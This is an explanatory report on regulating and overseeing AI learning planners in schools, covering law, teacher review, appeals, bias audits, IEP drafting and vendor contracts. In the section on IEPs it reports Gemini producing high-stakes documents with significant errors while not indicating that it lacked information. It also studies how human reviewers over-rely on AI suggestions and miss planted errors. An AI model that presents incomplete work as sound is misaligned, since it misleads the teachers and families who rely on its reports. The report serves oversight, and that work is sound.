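England's Department for Education issued safety standards for generative AI products in schools in January 2025 and expanded them a year later. The standards cover filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, testing and governance, and the newer version adds children's cognitive and emotional development. Suppliers should test products with a realistic range of users and test again before releasing a new version or model. The standards are guidance rather than legislation, but a school can write them into a contract.

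British equality law goes further than American federal enforcement now does. The Equality Act 2010 bars indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. A placement tool that underestimated students from one ethnic group could break the law even if nobody meant to discriminate. Schools must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled students.

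Britain, by contrast, relaxed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so organisations can automate significant decisions in more cases. They must still tell the person affected and give them a way to challenge the decision and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

### Which duties call for tests

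Most of these rules state a result and leave the method to the school or vendor.

| Rule | What it requires or recommends | Test that would help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, accuracy | The vendor declares accuracy and the measures used | Calibration of estimates; share of fully valid paths | The measure and the pass mark |
| AI Act, bias | The vendor looks for bias in its data that could lead to discrimination | Counterfactual audit; errors compared by group | The groups, sample size and acceptable gap |
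| Title VI | Schools do not treat students differently by race or national origin | Counterfactual audit | Whether to audit at all |
| IDEA evaluations | Assessments are valid and in a suitable language | Retesting in the student's first language | The choice of assessment |
| English product standards | Suppliers test with varied users and before each new version | The full set of checks, repeated after each update | The number of users and the pass mark |

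For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires vendors to define their measures and thresholds before testing, but it does not set the thresholds. A vendor could declare a high share of valid steps without mentioning how few long paths are free of errors. Buyers should therefore specify the measure, the path length and the student groups in the contract.

None of the rules in the table requires proof that students learn more. In the United States, however, the Every Student Succeeds Act requires programmes paid for with federal school-improvement money to be supported by at least one well-designed study that found a statistically significant benefit. A correlational study can qualify if it controls for differences between the students, but an inconclusive trial would not.

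## Keeping teachers and students in control

Many of these legal duties rely on a person noticing a bad plan and changing it. Whether anyone does depends on what the planner shows the reviewer, how much time the reviewer has, and what happens when a student objects.

### Before a plan reaches the student

A school should start by limiting the data that leaves its systems, a practice known as data minimisation. To choose between slope and vector decomposition for Student A, the LLM needs her goal, her mastery estimates, the permitted steps and any approved adjustments, such as extra time. It does not need her name, address or disciplinary record. The school can send a random code in place of her name and keep the list that matches codes to students.

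Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools to set clear rules on what student information staff may share, but it also advises teachers to describe their students' learning needs. A school can follow both pieces of advice by sharing learning needs without identifying the students. Students' own messages are harder to control, because a student may mention her family or an illness. Someone should read a sample of the requests as well as the list of data fields.

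Code then limits the options to admissible steps, and the catalogue limits them to material that staff have approved. The teacher's screen should show the choice, the evidence for it and the alternatives. For Student A, that means her estimate for slope (0.50), the answers it is based on, the arrow from slope to line equations, and the other permitted step, vector decomposition. A fluent explanation from the LLM is a poor substitute for these details. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations help only when they let people verify the AI's output.

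How much approval a decision needs should depend mainly on how hard it is to reverse.

| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Next exercise in a unit | The planner, but the student can ask for a different one |
| Order of units over the next two weeks | The planner, with a weekly summary for the teacher |
| Dropping a topic or changing the goal | The teacher, before the change takes effect |
| Keeping a student below the threshold on one item for two weeks | The teacher, after a short retest |
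| Course, track or final grade | Staff, after hearing from the student and her family |

The fourth row is for students like Student C, whose planner held her back without ever making a change large enough to trigger a review.

Knox (2026) explains in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* that Oklahoma requires an educator to review any AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom. The state also bars schools from using an AI tool as the primary basis for a grade, promotion or retention decision.

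### Once the plan is in use

Students and parents need a way to contest a plan, because they often have information the planner lacks. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, quote Greek teachers who doubted that an AI grader could account for a student's illness or lessons missed because a teacher was absent. Teachers interviewed for *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) reported that students questioned the fairness of AI evaluations, so teachers had to confirm, revise or clarify them.

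The simplest way to appeal is a button marked "I already know this", which opens a short quiz in a form the student can read. If she passes, the planner moves her on without waiting for a teacher. Other objections should go to a teacher, who replies within a week with a reason. If the family still disagrees, a second member of staff should decide. Confident students will probably use the button most, so the school still has to look for students who never complain.

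To answer an appeal, staff need a log that records, for each plan, the learner state, the permitted steps, the step chosen, anyone who changed or approved it, and the versions of the model, prompt, map and catalogue. Without the version numbers, nobody can tell whether Student A's path changed because of her answers or because of a software update. Staff also need access to the log. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Gemini for schools, administrators can read students' chat transcripts, but teachers cannot unless they have administrator rights.

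The district should compare groups of students every month. Useful figures include the share of students stuck on one item for two weeks, the difficulty of assigned work, how often teachers overrule the planner, and how many appeals succeed. The comparison should include teachers' changes because they can also introduce bias, for example if teachers move some students out of easy work more often than others.

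Staff should agree before launch on when to stop using the planner. Some faults, such as a plan based on another student's record, justify stopping at once. Others justify stopping only if they exceed an agreed limit. For example, a school might decide to stop the planner from holding students back if retests show that more than a fifth of those held back already knew the item. Students would then follow the teacher's usual order.

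It also has to be practical for a school to stop using a planner. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that 39 Democrats in Washington asked regulators to investigate Google after the company said that districts opting out of its AI features would lose access to its search engine. A school may keep using a bad planner if dropping it would also mean losing lessons or records.

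### Minecraft for a lesson on circles

Teacher review can catch mistakes that software misses. Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* describes an AI chatbot that suggested Minecraft for a lesson on circles, radius and diameter. The video game's world consists of blocks and has no true circles.

The example comes from a news report on research led by Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University. The main text of the study, *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026), does not mention Minecraft, but it describes many similar corrections. Seven maths teachers used ChatGPT to adapt textbook problems to their students' interests and produced 143 personalised versions. The teachers objected to half a coin, a driver breaking the speed limit, seventh-graders buying curtain rods and a problem that tracked a person's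 weight.

These corrections took time. The teachers used 558 prompts and averaged about four minutes per problem, so one new version of a ten-problem assignment would take about 40 minutes. The researchers had hoped for four versions of each problem but soon found this unworkable. Students rated the problems only about 2.5 out of 5 for interest. Many wanted references to their own favourite games or singers, which a teacher writing for a whole class cannot provide.

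The study shows that teachers can find faults, but not how many they miss. The teachers were probably also more careful than usual, because they had two hours of training, and two researchers watched them and asked for their reasons. Walkington and colleagues themselves warn that involving a teacher does not guarantee that she will check the output, or check it well.

*Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that added four AI agents to check each problem before a teacher saw it. One agent compared the mathematics with the original problem. Even so, one teacher received a circle problem that had become a general proportion problem with no circles, and she asked for the circles to be restored. If a planner had assigned that problem without a teacher's review, it could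 have recorded that students had mastered circles when they had practised only proportion.

### How often teachers change what AI writes

The eight teachers in the follow-up accepted 166 of 212 problems, or 78 per cent, without changes. Other studies report similar rates. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), teachers sent students 77.8 per cent of 1,349 AI feedback drafts without changes. About half of the 117 teachers never edited a draft, while the most active tenth revised roughly two-thirds of theirs. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, supervising tutors approved more than 76 per cent of LearnLM's messages with at most two characters changed.

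A high approval rate may mean the drafts were good or the reviewers were not looking closely. The LearnLM pupils did well on new problems, which suggests most of the messages were good. But no pupil in that trial used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial did not measure what supervision added. In Walkington and colleagues' follow-up, students made 18 comments describing unclear mathematics in versions teachers had approved.

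### Experiments with known errors

Planting errors in the AI's suggestions gives a better test of reviewers. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI's suggested answers were right 80 per cent of the time. The table shows how often people answered incorrectly on the items the AI got wrong.

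| Help on screen | Tutors wrong, % | Online participants wrong, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 54 |
| AI's answer | 66 | 76 |
| AI's answer with written reasons | 75 | 80 |

These items were hard even without AI, but a wrong suggestion made people's judgments worse, and people were more likely to follow it when it came with written reasons. The tutors also overruled many correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 70 per cent without AI and 73 per cent with the AI's answer and reasons, which was still lower than the accuracy of the AI alone. They typically spent only 6 to 12 seconds on each item, and a slower review might catch more errors.

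The experiment by Goulas and colleagues is closer to the problem of students held back by a low estimate. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw an exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The fair score was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggested score came from either a colleague or an AI system.

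When the suggested score was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave scores that were an average of 1.4 points from the fair score, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the suggested score was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference. Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology seemed to defer most to harsh AI scores, although the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

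Seeing a score at all influenced teachers more than its source did. Even when they had a colleague's score and the right answers, teachers corrected only about half of a three-point error. A low mastery estimate resembles a harsh mark, so a teacher who sees 0.12 beside Student C's name may accept it too readily. This is an inference from a short survey about grading, and nobody has run the same experiment with learning paths.

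Warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of people who had been warned reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of those who had not. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, and people who notice an error may not correct it.

Training teachers to recognise AI writing seems less promising. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers guessed whether feedback came from an expert, a peer or an LLM. They identified the LLM's feedback only 36 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. More encouragingly, the quality of the feedback predicted how much of it they used, but their beliefs about who wrote it did not.

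Making reviewers think before they see the answer has better support. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* cites research in which such forced pauses reduced over-reliance, although users liked them less. For a few plans each week, a teacher could write down the next step she would choose before seeing the planner's choice. The school could also add deliberately wrong plans to the review queue, tell teachers it does so, and count how many they catch. If they catch 15 of 20, the true catch rate is probably between 53 and 89 per cent, so schools should pool their results to narrow that range.

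### A pattern that no single plan reveals

Even a teacher who judges every plan correctly cannot detect bias from a single plan. Suppose a planner assigns an easier unit to 30 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, although the groups have similar records. Each assignment may look reasonable because many students do need easier work. The individual behaviour plans in Common Sense Media's test looked innocuous for the same reason.

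Comparing all her students would not help much either. With 60 students in each group, she would expect 18 easier assignments in one and 12 in the other, a gap that often arises by chance. A standard statistical test would detect the bias only about a quarter of the time, and would need about 290 students in each group to detect it 80 per cent of the time. Collecting more weekly plans for the same 120 students cannot replace a larger sample, because a student who gets easy work one week will probably get it the next. The district or vendor therefore has to monitor for bias between groups.

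### Four hours of review a week

If a teacher has 120 students and spends two minutes reviewing each student's weekly plan, she needs four hours a week, or 144 hours over a 36-week school year. Few teachers have that time, and two minutes is barely enough to compare a plan with the student's recent work.

A teacher could review only the high-impact changes and a random sample of the other plans. For example, if 12 of 120 plans a week contain a change that needs her approval, and she also reads ten of the others, she checks 22 plans a week.

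| Approach | Plans read | Minutes per plan | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every plan | 120 | 2 | 4 hours |
| High-impact changes plus a random sample | 12 + 10 | 5 | 1 hour 50 minutes |

With the second approach, she has more than twice as long for each plan she reads and needs less than half the total time. However, most faulty routine plans will reach students unread, so the approach is suitable only when those plans are easy to reverse.

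The sample is mainly meant to show how common faults are. If 5 per cent of routine plans have a serious fault, a weekly sample of ten has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one, rising to 87 per cent over four weeks. But if the teacher misses two faults in three, as the tutors did when they saw the AI's wrong answers, her chance of finding at least one over four weeks is only about half. Reading every plan would not solve this, because she would still miss two-thirds of the faulty ones.

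### Individualised education programmes

An individualised education programme (IEP) sets out the goals and services for a disabled student in an American school. A team that includes the student's parents agrees on it. IEPs are a hard case for AI because the paperwork takes up time that teachers could spend with students, but a mistake can affect a child for a year or more.

Studies of LLM drafting have been fairly positive. *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism* (2024) randomly assigned 30 special-education teachers to write goals with or without ChatGPT. Both groups got written guidelines, and the ChatGPT group also got a handout on using it. GovTech reports that the ChatGPT group's goals scored higher on a standard rating instrument. Edutopia describes a study by Danielle Waterfield and her team in which teachers wrote goals from a student's profile and had ChatGPT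 draft others from the same information. The two sets of goals did not differ significantly in their ratings for clarity, measurability and four other qualities.

These studies rated how well the goals were written, not whether children made progress. A goal of reading 80 words a minute may be clear and measurable but useless to a child whose main difficulty is speaking. The researchers also gave ChatGPT the student's profile, whereas a real team has to work out what belongs in it.

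Common Sense Media advises against using AI for IEPs largely because the AI skips the work of drawing on many sources over a long period. When its testers tried Gemini for schools, it drafted IEPs and even a notice moving a student from a public to a non-public school setting, without the context it needed. Many of the high-stakes documents contained significant errors of fact or policy, and Gemini did not indicate when it lacked information. New teachers, who might want the most help, may also lack the experience to spot such problems.

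There is still a case for drafting IEPs with AI assistance. IEPs written without it are not always very individual. Coleman, a researcher reviewing 1,100 IEPs from before consumer AI tools existed, could often tell which ones came from the same teacher because the language and objectives were repetitive (Education Week, 2025). Harkins-Brown argues in an interview with GovTech that help with the procedural parts could give teams more time to make sure the document reflects what the child needs. Yuan and Hart Barnett (2026) recommend prompts that describe the student's strengths and needs, followed by a review by the whole team.

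The evidence supports a narrow use, in which a team studies the child's records and agrees on a goal, and may then ask an LLM to make the goal's wording clearer. The LLM should not choose the goal, the services or the placement. The planner should then treat the approved IEP as fixed instructions. For example, if the IEP requires someone to read questions aloud, the planner should not lower a mastery estimate because of answers the student gave without that help.

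### What vendors promise

Vendors have made their firmest promises about data. In September 2026, Microsoft agreed to school AI standards with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a national union, and its New York City affiliate. AFT (2026) describes the protections as legally enforceable. In November, Anthropic signed a binding agreement that AFT (2026) expects to cover thousands of schools.

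The main terms, as Keierleber lists them, bar Microsoft from using student or teacher data to train AI models and from offering chatbots designed to foster emotional attachment. They also require the company to report a data breach within 72 hours, and they let a school end the contract and seek damages if the company breaks them. *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Microsoft will offer these terms to every district. But they bind the company only where a district adds them to its contract, and by December only about two dozen districts had expressed interest.

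On 2 December, Microsoft added a guide that explains in plain language how schools use its AI tools and what controls educators have. Such a guide may help parents ask better questions, but it does not give them a right to contest their child's plan.

Critics say the promises leave out the most important questions. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium on AI in the city's classrooms, told Keierleber that the standards were "a giant nothingburger" because they did not adequately address the effects on learning and well-being. In *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft*, written for the children's advocacy group Fairplay, Verghese (2026) praises the strong limits on data but hopes schools will not take the agreement as proof that the products are safe and effective.

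Knox proposes that districts add a bias test to the privacy check they already run before buying a product, and reject any tool that fails. The timing is sensible, but districts would have to define failure in advance and repeat the test after every major update. A privacy check alone is not enough. Common Sense Media, for example, rated Gemini low-risk for its use of data but high-risk for effectiveness. None of the Microsoft terms that Keierleber lists sets a minimum for valid paths, accurate estimates or learning gains.

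### An acceptance checklist

A district can put these requirements into its contract and ask for the evidence before students use the planner. If evidence on mastery estimates or learning gains is missing, the district could still try using the planner to choose exercises, but should not use it for decisions that are hard to reverse.

| Requirement | Evidence to demand | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
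| The planner sends only necessary data | The full text of sample requests to the LLM, with each field's purpose and deletion date | A privacy policy |
| Mastery estimates are accurate | Calibration by skill and student group, plus retests of a random sample of students held back | One overall accuracy figure |
| Paths follow the curriculum | The share of full-length paths with no errors, checked against a map that teachers have verified | Accuracy on single steps |
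| Plans fit the student | Results when testers change one relevant or irrelevant fact at a time | A few well-chosen examples |
| Background does not change the plan unfairly | A counterfactual audit of the finished product, with raw differences and margins of error | A statement that the planner ignores race or sex |
| Students learn more | A randomised trial with a final exam taken without AI, or an agreement to run one | Satisfaction scores or simulated gains |
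| Teachers can check a recommendation | A demonstration that shows the estimate, the answers behind it, the prerequisites and the alternatives | Reasons written by the LLM |
| Review catches mistakes | The share of planted errors that teachers found, and how long they spent on each plan | The share of plans that teachers approved |
| Families can contest a plan | A test appeal followed from the first objection to the corrected plan, with dates | A general support address |
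| Staff can reconstruct a decision | The complete log of a plan at least a month old, including all version numbers | A chat transcript alone |
| The district monitors groups | A sample monthly report with group sizes, appeals and teachers' changes | An average for all students |
| IEP supports stay in place | Tests in which the planner has a reason to override an approved support and does not | An instruction in the prompt |
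| Updates trigger new tests | A contract term requiring advance notice, and results for the version students will use | Results for an earlier version |
| The school can stop the planner | A trial shutdown in which students keep their lessons and records, and the name of the person who can order it | A right to cancel at the end of the year |
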